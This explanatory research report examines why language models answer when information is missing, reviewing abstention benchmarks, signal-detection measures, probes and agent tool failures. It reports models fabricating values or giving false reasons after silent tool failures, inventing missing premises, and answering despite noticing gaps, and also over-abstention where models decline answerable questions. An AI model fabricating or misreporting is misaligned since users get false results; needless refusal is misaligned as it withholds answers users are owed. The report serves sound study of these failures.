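# Why language models answer without enough information, and how agent pipelines can make them stop

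## What it means to abstain, and where it can fail

A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of text, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. This produces fluent sentences whether or not the model has the facts it needs. A model with no access to a bank account can still answer a question about its balance with a plausible sum. It should instead reply that the balance is not available, which researchers call abstention. Models abstain less often than they should, and the reason is hard to see from outside because several different faults produce the same confident answer.

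Much of what a deployed model reads comes from software rather than from the user. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can use them as well as its training. A tool call is structured text in which the model names an outside function, such as a database lookup, and fills in its arguments. The software runs the function and gives the model the resulting data, called the payload. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the payload and choosing the next step until the run ends. The software that runs the loop is called the harness.

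*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that combines these parts. A user wants the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The model calls the account tool correctly, and the tool returns the status "ok" but puts the string #Zx!! where the balance should be. The model therefore has no balance to give, even though every component has reported success.

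### Abstention and safety refusal

A survey of the field, *Know Your Limits* by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention as a model's refusal to answer a query. The definition is deliberately wide. It covers a plain "I don't know", and it also covers partial abstention, such as a reply that declares the question unanswerable and then offers a guess. Wen and colleagues sort the grounds for abstaining into three perspectives:

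- The query: the question is ambiguous or incomplete, the supplied context does not settle it, or nobody could know the answer.
- The model's knowledge: an answer exists, but this model is too likely to get it wrong.
- Human values: an answer might harm someone, invade their privacy or offend against some other norm.

Their formal version gives each perspective a score between 0 and 1. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers fully if all are 1. In all other cases, the designer chooses how to combine the scores.

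Safety refusal belongs to the human-values perspective. A model that refuses to write malware may have all the information it needs, so we can infer little from how well it refuses about whether it would notice a missing quantity in a math problem. From here on, this report uses "abstention" more narrowly to mean declining to give the requested answer or take the requested action because the information needed is missing or unreliable. For an agent, this can include withholding a payment.

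Even in the narrower sense, abstention covers different kinds of cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a maths problem that omits a quantity, a passage that omits the answer, and a question whose answer nobody knows. A model should abstain in all three cases, but it may not represent them the same way internally. A model has sufficient context when the supplied text supports a definite answer. Declining to answer then is over-abstention, which deprives the user of an answer the text supports.

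### From evidence to action

Between the payload and a useful abstention lie several stages, and the account example can go wrong at any of them.

| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence arrives | The payload shows that the lookup failed | The payload carries the status "ok" |
| Detection | The model recognises that #Zx!! is not a balance | The model takes it for one, or passes over it |
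| Decision | The model gives up on stating a balance | The model supplies a likely figure |
| Report | The reply states that the service returned an unreadable value | The reply blames a policy that does not exist |
| Action by the software | The harness stops, or sends the case to a person | The harness passes the reply on as a finished result |

A capability gap is a failure at detection, where the model cannot distinguish sufficient from insufficient information. Instructing it to admit ignorance does not help much, because it fails to recognise when the instruction applies. Closing this gap takes a better model or an outside check on the evidence. An instruction-following gap is a failure at follow-through, which covers the decision and the report. The model recognises that it lacks information but answers anyway, even though it was told to report this or could reasonably be expected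 to. Better wording, training or a compulsory status field might close this gap.

Some experimental evidence supports treating detection and decision as separate steps. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) propose that a model first forms a level of confidence and then compares it with a threshold. They tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to its internal activations while it worked through multiple-choice trivia. The abstention rate was 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence push and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence push. Changes in confidence accounted for about 67% of the effect, and changes in the rule for turning confidence into a choice accounted for about 26%. So the steps are separable, but an intervention aimed at confidence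 also changed the decision rule. All the questions had answers, so the experiment concerns gaps in the model's knowledge more than gaps in the evidence it is given.

Neither gap covers failures that the input does not report. Sethi and colleagues call a failure signalled when the response reports it, for instance with the status "error", and unsignalled when the response reports success but holds nothing usable. Unsignalled failures also occur outside experiments that plant them. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) examined 53,078 recorded responses from real web services, all marked successful. In one, a flight-information service had returned an error message about an invalid identifier, and in another, a market-data tool had returned an empty object instead of data. Empty results are harder to interpret, since zero rows may mean that no record exists or that the search used a category name the service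 does not know. *SilentProbe* (2026) ran agents against production services, and 94 runs ended on a zero-row response. The agents had tried another value in only 11 of those runs, and no retry recovered a result.

A task may also offer no way to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions without an option to abstain, and it got 63.7% right. When they repeated the questions with that option, the model took it 56.6% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, and right answers fell to 30.0%. Many of the original errors thus came from having to choose an answer, but the new prompt also urged caution, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the option from the effect of encouraging the model to use it. Deployed systems have a milder form of this problem. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts that ship with nine production agent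 frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

### Evidence that could tell the faults apart

The natural place to look for detection is the reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models show signs of recognising unanswerable questions while they reason and then often fail to abstain. When a model remarks on a missing premise and then answers firmly, the cause may be an instruction-following gap, or the model may voice doubts about every problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a detection rate only for questions that lack information. Without knowing how often models voice the same doubts about sound questions, one cannot tell recognition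 from habitual hesitation.

Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained probes on five models to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in a standard collection called SelfAware. The probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random pair of questions, one of each kind, in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing. But a classifier that used only the words of the question scored 0.87, because the unanswerable questions in that collection are worded differently. On real user questions with false premises, where wording is less of a clue, the probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.73 and the word-based classifier to 0.59. The probes therefore still detected some internal signal, but a much weaker one. Kamiński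 and colleagues trained probes on dialogues that revealed a task piece by piece. Those probes could tell when enough information had arrived, but no better than a classifier that saw only the user's words.

A further difficulty would remain even with better data. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a probe shows that activations contain information, but the model's later computation may never use it. A probe can therefore succeed whether the model registers the information but disregards it or never uses it.

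Changing only the wording seems a cleaner test. If the same model, with the same evidence, abstains under one instruction but not another, the failure under the weaker wording can hardly be a fixed inability. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to abstain below a stated level of confidence. With the prompt they had written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%. They then generated 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced abstention above 80% when the required confidence was 100%. Anyone who had tried only the original wording might have concluded that the model lacked the ability. But higher abstention under new wording doesn't show that the model had already detected the gap, because the wording can change detection too. In one of the models that Gu and colleagues tested, an instruction to check for missing information before solving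 raised final abstention, but it also raised the share of traces that mentioned the gap from 45.3% to 56.5%.

Developers can also keep the instructions fixed and change only what the tool reports. Under a typical deployment prompt, Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest replies when the payload had the status "error". When it had the status "ok" and the word [REDACTED] in place of the value, 45.3% of replies were dishonest, either stating an unsupported value or giving a false reason for withholding one. The model could evidently report a failure when the tool declared it. In the other cases, it is unclear whether the model missed the failure or inferred it and carried on. The redacted payload also put text in the answer field that the model could repeat, which the error payload did not. When the payload was cut off before the value, still with the status "ok", only 3.5% of replies were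 dishonest, so I would be wary of attributing the whole difference to the status.

Retraining is the most forceful intervention and perhaps the hardest to interpret. If a model abstains well after modest training, the training may have created the ability or built on one that was already there. When Gu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with rewards for abstaining on questions with missing premises, abstention rose from 18.6% to 52.7% and mentions of the gap in the trace rose from 45.3% to 64.7%, so both stages had changed. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that the kind of training matters. They asked models whether it was wise to use a given tool in a given situation. When they trained a model to imitate a copy of itself that they had steered towards acting, it became readier to act, with no significant change in how well it told good cases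 from bad. Training on the correct answers improved its judgement and also changed its readiness to act.

### More abstention is not better discrimination

That difference between judgement and readiness has a standard measure. Signal detection theory models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Here the signal is an unanswerable question and the report is an abstention. The hit rate H is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of answerable questions on which it does. Discrimination and the threshold, or criterion, are then

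d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.645. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of question better. A higher c means that it needs more evidence before it abstains.

Suppose a model abstains on 30 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones. Its developer adds a sentence about admitting uncertainty to the system prompt, and the model then abstains on 70 of the unanswerable questions and 40 of the answerable ones.

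| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions on 100 unanswerable questions | 30 | 70 |
| Abstentions on 100 answerable questions | 5 | 40 |
| Right choices between answering and abstaining, of 200 | 125 | 130 |
| d′ | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| c | 1.08 | −0.14 |

For the old prompt, d′ is −0.524 + 1.645, or about 1.12. For the new one it is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78. With the new prompt, the model abstains on more than twice as many unanswerable questions and makes slightly more right choices overall, but it separates the two kinds of question less well. Had d′ stayed at 1.12, a hit rate of 70% would have come with about 28 needless abstentions instead of 40. With only 100 questions of each kind, the fall in d′ could be chance, since its standard error is about 0.3 if the two runs are independent. Even so, the figures don't support the claim that the new prompt made the model better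 at recognising missing information.

Real prompts behave much like this. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. Under an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly contested none of the false premises. When also instructed to point out false assumptions, it contested 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions, for a d′ of about 0.47. Qwen2.5-7B contested 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so its d′ was roughly zero. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) examined the related problem of safety refusals, comparing eight families of system prompt across 13 models. The choice of family affected the criterion much more than d′, and all 13 models were readier to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering.

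The criterion can also change between versions of a model. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found that c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 between two DeepSeek generations, while d′ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32. The newer model was about as good at telling when to act, but more inclined to act. Models that differ in this way can still have nearly the same accuracy. On a benchmark of when to call a tool, Dong and colleagues found two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, though one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples.

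A low d′ corresponds approximately to a capability gap, and a high criterion to an instruction-following gap. The match is only approximate because d′ is calculated from what the model does, so a model that detects missing information but acts on it erratically will also score low. In Wagner's experiment, for example, a probe on Llama's activations decided which questions would get the instruction to challenge premises. The model then contested 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, for a d′ of about 0.88, nearly double the d′ with the instruction alone. The extra discrimination came from information already present in the model's activations.

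## How often models answer when they should not

In most tests of abstention, the model gets one prompt, writes one reply and has no tools for looking anything up. The results depend on what kind of information is missing and on whether the prompt mentions abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses questions without a definite answer, and in its main runs the prompt does not mention abstaining. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) takes matching questions and passages, alters them until the text no longer supports an answer, and gives the model explicit codes for declining. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests for gaps in what the model has learned. It asks hard factual questions that all have answers, supplies no documents, and tells the model to admit when it does not know.

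| Study | What is missing | Does the prompt mention abstaining? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | A needed detail, a true premise or any agreed answer | Only in one added experiment | Share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Support for an answer in the supplied text | Yes, with a code for each reason | Share of flawed cases that the model declines for the right reason |
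| Jackson and colleagues | The model's own knowledge | Yes | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |

### Twenty collections of unanswerable questions

Kirichenko and colleagues began with 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstaining is the right response to at least some questions. They also made three new datasets from standard maths and science tests, using problems that give some background before the final question. They paired each original problem with a copy containing only the final question. The benchmark has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison.

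The questions cover six reasons to abstain. Nobody may know the answer, the question may rest on a false premise, or the answer may have changed since the model's training. The answer may also depend on personal opinion, the user's meaning may be unclear, or the context may lack a necessary detail. For example, a user might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

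A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues counted as abstention any reply that avoided a direct answer, including one that stated its uncertainty or answered only part of the question. On a sample that people had labelled by hand, the judge was right 88% of the time. If it erred equally often on abstentions and answers, it would make models look more alike than they are. A model that abstained on 80% of the questions would score about 73%, and one that abstained on 20% would score about 27%.

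Results varied widely between datasets. Some models abstained almost perfectly on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows, and some almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages among the models in the main comparison, but neither led on every dataset. A model's average is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a particular kind of missing information.

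Average abstention barely changed between the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the much larger version with 405 billion. On maths problems with the background removed, models that solved more of the intact problems also abstained more, but on questions about recent events, the more accurate models abstained less. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but they show that abstention need not improve with general ability.

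Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, using the copies its developers released after each stage of training. Training on example answers, and then on people's preferences between answers, raised abstention in most of the six categories. But abstention fell for questions with missing context, most sharply during the training on example answers. These questions most resemble a failed document search, where the question is sound but the text lacks the answer. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, lowered abstention overall.

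The best-known result comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was made from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 was made from Qwen 2.5 32B. The models in each pair share their original training and architecture, so they differ mainly in the added reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were also worse at abstaining on maths and science questions, where their training had made them more accurate, and they often invented the missing background.

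Giving the models more room to reason did not fix this. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens (fragments of text), its accuracy improved, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of incomplete maths problems and less often on another. The same change to OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Two pairs of models are limited evidence about reasoning training in general, and the experiment forced a final answer once the limit ran out, which may have cut off some reasoning that was heading towards abstention. However, the Tülu result, which comes from a different model, points the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite answers are the cause.

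In their last experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing when the model should abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, and precision (the share of abstentions that were justified) did not fall significantly. But the researchers regard the prompt as a practical aid that is unlikely to fix an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

The precision result is more encouraging than that verdict. In the earlier worked example, the new prompt lowered precision from 86% to 64%. If precision had stayed at 86%, the model would have made about 12 needless abstentions alongside the 70 justified ones, instead of 40, and d′ would have risen to about 1.72 instead of falling. Whenever abstention on unanswerable questions rises and precision stays exactly the same, the model must be separating the two kinds of question better. "No significant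 loss" is a weaker finding than no change at all, and an overall figure can hide losses on particular datasets. Still, the prompt seems to have done more than make the models generally reluctant to answer, and at least some of the failures without it were not due to a fixed limit on the models' abilities.

### Passages altered so that they no longer support an answer

Separate collections of answerable and unanswerable questions can differ in wording, as those in SelfAware do, and a model may respond to the wording alone. Muhamed and colleagues reduced this problem by altering answerable cases to make them unanswerable. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, each with a passage that contains the answer. They used only questions that all the leading models in their study had answered correctly from that passage, so if a model failed on an altered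 version, the difficulty of the original question was unlikely to be the cause.

The alterations followed 176 written instructions covering six kinds of flaw:

- The text is ambiguous, for instance about which sense of "bat" it means.
- The text contradicts itself, giving revenue as $10 million in one place and $12 million in another.
- A necessary fact is absent, such as the name of the chief executive.
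- The question assumes something that the text contradicts, such as the existence of a "Mars division".
- The question needs a different level of detail, such as a city's average income when the text has two salaries.
- The question asks for an opinion or prediction where the text has only facts.

Each flaw has a mild, a medium and a severe version. A competent reader can resolve the mild version, so the model should still answer. It should decline when the flaw is medium or severe. Without the mild cases, a model could get a perfect score by declining whenever something in the passage looked odd.

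Muhamed and colleagues had several language models write the altered cases and kept a case only if all the models approved it. Unanimity was a reasonable requirement because the models passed, on average, 91.0% of their own cases and 82.1% of each other's. This produced 1,600 single-document cases. A second set of 1,506 cases, drawn from a different source, GaRAGe, used several documents per question. An expert checked 180 cases from each set and accepted 93.1% of the first and 88.3% of the second. About one in nine of the multi-document cases may therefore be faulty, so small differences between models on that set are hard to interpret.

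Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models, telling each to either answer or return a code for the flaw it found. On single documents, Claude-4-Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. On several documents, DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%, and Claude-4-Sonnet fell to 36.1%. The number of documents may not account for the whole drop, because the two test sets also differ in their source material and mix of flaws.

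These percentages can understate how often models declined to answer, because Muhamed and colleagues counted a refusal as correct only if the model returned the right code. A model that declined to answer from a contradictory passage but gave the code for missing information got no credit, although its user would have received no false answer. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 47.4%, may therefore have declined to answer some of the other 52.6% of flawed cases.

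The scoring distinguishes knowing when to refuse from knowing why. A model can notice that something is wrong with a passage and still misidentify the fault. The reason matters because software could respond to a missing fact by searching again, and to an ambiguous question by asking the user. But the codes sometimes overlap. If a passage never mentions the division that a question asks about, a reader could reasonably report either missing information or a false premise, so some of the errors about "why" may be disagreements over classification.

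A model that rarely answers when it should decline may also decline too often when it should answer. On single documents, GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the cases that it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of the cases that it should have answered. Its accuracy at naming the flaw was 54.1%. The answerable cases all had a mild flaw, and GPT-4o had answered the unaltered versions of these questions correctly, so these results do not mean that it would refuse 60% of questions about clean text.

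In signal detection terms, a hit rate of 95.7% and a false-alarm rate of 60% give a d′ of about 1.46 and a c of about −0.99. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate was above 60%, so its true d′ was somewhat lower. The model distinguished the two kinds of case to some extent, but it abstained on very slight evidence. Language models are usually criticized for the opposite tendency, but the prompt here offered refusal as one of two standard responses. The same model could lean toward answering on other questions without such a prompt.

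Muhamed and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. The models reported the highest possible confidence for more than 73% of responses, but their accuracy ranged from 40% to 69%. Setting a threshold on stated confidence would therefore filter out few of the bad answers. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved refusal in this study. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that size did not help, but their result for reasoning was worse.

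### Current models on questions beyond their knowledge

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, applies AA-Omniscience to new models as they appear, so it offers a more recent picture. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. Each has a short, exact answer, and the model must answer from memory, without documents or tools. Another language model marks the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

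hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 59% means the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest. It does not mean that 59% of the model's answers were wrong.

The prompt instructs the model to make clear when it does not know the answer or needs more context or tools, and adds that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A high rate therefore cannot be excused on the grounds that the model had no reason to think it could decline. In October 2026 the firm introduced version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes changes to the questions, warns against direct comparison with older scores, and mentions no change to the prompt.

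The strongest models differ greatly in how often they answer when they should not. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. The other two rates are on the firm's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

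| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Strong language models therefore do not have to guess often. Leading companies' models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack information, and a developer cannot infer a model's rate from its general ability. The rate can also change quickly within one company. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that, on the earlier version of the test, OpenAI's rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The two figures for Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that the effort setting also matters, but one model is not enough to establish that more reasoning leads to more guessing.

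The Gemini results don't show that the models are better at identifying which questions they can't answer, because abstaining at random also lowers the hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100%, since it never abstains. If it instead abstains on a random half of the questions, it will on average give 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones and abstain 50 times, for a rate of 20 out of 70, or 29%. It also loses half of its correct answers, which the hallucination rate does not penalize.

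Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which partly guards against this. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counts abstentions as zero. In the coin-tossing example, the net score would fall from 20 to 10. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads the current table with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Of the 21% of questions it did not get right, it therefore answered more than half wrongly instead of abstaining, a hallucination rate of about 57%.

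Such a model can still mislead its users no more often than one with a much lower hallucination rate. A model that answered 40% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 20% would also give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest in the table, at 8%.

Comparisons are more informative when two models have the same accuracy. In the original results, GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers and Grok 4 about 39, so Grok 4 was more useful for this set of questions. The comparison doesn't show which model judged its own knowledge better, because Grok 4 might have known more of the answers and withheld some of them.

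### The stage at which the failure occurs

A hallucination rate does not separate wrong answers caused by a capability gap from those caused by an instruction-following gap, so two models with opposite faults could both have a rate of 59%. The codes in RefusalBench distinguish noticing a flaw from naming it, but only when a model has declined to answer. When a model answers from a contradictory passage, its answer does not show whether it missed the contradiction or knowingly picked one of the two figures.

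A model that is given documents may answer wrongly because they lack the necessary information or because it misreads them. Researchers can separate these cases by first checking whether the documents support an answer. Agents need separate tests because they have options that a model giving a single reply does not, such as searching again.

Kirichenko and colleagues scored only the final answer in their main results, but they also gave the judge the reasoning traces of the two reasoning models. The judge then found many more expressions of uncertainty, often in traces that ended in a definite answer. The models may therefore have detected that information was missing and answered anyway. But the judge's precision also fell, which means that the traces contained doubt about answerable questions too, and some of it may have been routine. The effect was particularly marked for s1.1, whose training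 had encouraged it to write "Wait" and to criticise its own work at length.

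## Whether models detect that information is missing

Models may routinely express doubt in their reasoning traces, whether or not information is missing, so several research groups have examined their activations instead. Activations are lists of numbers, usually several thousand long, that each layer of a model produces for every token and that later layers use. If these numbers differ systematically between answerable and unanswerable questions, the model has information it could use to detect that a question is unanswerable, even if its response doesn't reflect this.

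### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, researchers take questions with known labels, run each one through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer and token, often the last token before the reply begins. They then fit a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for unanswerable questions and low for answerable ones. The language model does not change. The researchers then test the probe on questions they kept out of training.

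The usual score is AUROC. Suppose a probe gives three unanswerable questions the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three answerable ones the values 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The unanswerable question has the higher value in seven of the nine possible pairs of one unanswerable and one answerable question, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and still lead to poor decisions if its threshold is badly set.

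If a probe's values for answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ in signal detection theory of about 2.3, and an AUROC of 0.70 to about 0.74. With a threshold that catches 70% of unanswerable questions, the better probe would wrongly flag about 4% of answerable questions and the weaker one about 41%.

### A direction for unanswerability

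Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used an even simpler method than logistic regression. They gave two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, passages with questions that the passage either did or did not answer. At each layer, and at each of several token positions just before the reply, they averaged the activations for each kind of question and subtracted one average from the other:

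v = mean(h for unanswerable) − mean(h for answerable)

Each layer and position gives one candidate direction. To choose among them, the researchers added each one to the model's activations on a separate set of questions. They kept the one that most increased the probability of a reply starting with "unanswerable", the word they had prompted the model to use. The chosen directions came from layers near the middle of the models. The researchers could then classify a new question by measuring how far its activations lay along the chosen direction.

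The direction did slightly worse than a trained classifier on the collection of questions it came from. Its average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases caught, was 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma, compared with 86.5% and 87.8% for the classifier. The direction generally transferred better to other collections. The share of unanswerable questions caught fell by an average of 7.4% for the direction and 30.2% for the classifier, although the classifier transferred better to one of the four collections. A classifier with freely fitted weights seems to pick up more of the peculiarities of its training data.

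Resetting the threshold for each new collection brought the direction's performance within 2.6% of that of a direction derived from that collection. The ranking of questions therefore transferred better than the threshold, but resetting the threshold requires labelled examples of the new kind. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared probes with features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many patterns, only a few of them active at a time. Both kinds of detector varied greatly in quality on unfamiliar data.

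Lavi and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what the model does. Adding it at full strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered those rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. Adding the direction therefore made the models more likely to abstain but no better at choosing when, with a d′ of only 0.2, compared with about 1.2 when the researchers subtracted it. Some effect was expected because the researchers had selected the direction for its power to produce abstention. The experiment does not show how much a model relies on this direction without steering.

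### How the signal enters the decision

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured whether ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters leaned towards answering or abstaining when left undisturbed. Just before the reply begins, a model assigns a score to every possible first token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that would start an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that would start an abstention, such as "Unsure". This difference, the margin, is positive when the model leans towards answering, and its sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

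As a detector of unanswerable questions, the margin had an average AUROC of 0.81 over three datasets. The models still leaned towards answering (a positive margin) on 27% of the unanswerable questions, and towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones.

To locate the parts of the model responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and to each feed-forward block, which processes tokens one at a time. They trained the gates to widen the difference in margin between the two kinds of question, while pushing all the gates towards open in one run and towards shut in another. The components that mattered, typically about 5% of the total, were those whose gates did not move as pushed. Components that made answering more likely were concentrated in earlier layers. Those that made abstaining more likely mostly took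 effect in the last fifth of the model, often too weakly to reverse the lean towards answering that had already built up.

Moderately strengthening the abstention components reduced wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. d′ rose only from about 1.00 to 1.07, so the change was again almost entirely in the threshold. A small classifier that took each component's contribution separately did better. It raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points and reduced needless abstentions to 12.7%. The components therefore hold information that the model loses when it adds them into one margin. Some of the improvement came from training on the same datasets, and the average gain was 6.9 points on two datasets that the classifier was not trained on.

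### Interrupting the reasoning

A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens before it answers, which gives it room to detect that information is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested five open reasoning models on competition maths problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. The models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

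The models failed in two ways. Sometimes a model invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and gave a hallucinated answer. Other times it kept returning to the same difficulty until it reached a limit of 10,000 tokens without answering, which the researchers call cognitive fixation. One model did this on a problem that used the symbol ⊗ without defining it. It noted that the problem might lack information, but kept guessing what the symbol meant.

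| Model | Correct abstention | Hallucinated answer | Cognitive fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

Failing to stop was therefore more common than inventing an answer in these three models, a difference that an abstention rate alone would hide.

The researchers then cut failed traces short at many points and immediately prompted the model for its final answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model could give a correct "I don't know" at such a point. It could also do so in a notable share of the cases that had ended in invented answers. A second prompt asked the model to explain why the question was unanswerable, and most explanations were right. But that prompt tells the model that the question is unanswerable, so it tests only whether the model can find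 a flaw after learning that one exists.

The interruption test also has a weakness, because a model halfway through an answerable problem may not have an answer yet. Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In it, an "I don't know" at an interruption triggered a warning about missing information. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by between 0.7 and 6 percentage points, depending on the model, so false alarms were either fairly rare or fairly harmless.

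The same study trained one probe per layer on the output of the attention heads, using 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems and 1,000 tokens from each reasoning trace. It averaged each probe's predictions over all the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and mostly passed 80% by the end. With the full trace, the best layers had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94. Part of the late rise could come from the model's writing, since a trace that remarks on a missing condition is easy to classify. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Kamiński and colleagues probed one of the same models on the prompt alone, before any reasoning, and obtained 0.87 on these problems and 0.95 on a set of simpler word problems.

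When the probe triggered the warning, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one point. The gain may not hold for newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tried the method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with a prompt that already told the model to stop if information was missing. Abstention accuracy was 0.792 with the probe and 0.794 without it. The prompt in the original experiment also invited abstention, so the instruction alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The newer model may have had fewer unused signals for a probe to exploit.

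### Familiar names

A model answering from memory needs to recognise gaps in its knowledge. *Do I Know This Entity?* used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that mark whether it recognises an entity, such as a person or a film, as one it can recall facts about. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse to answer questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

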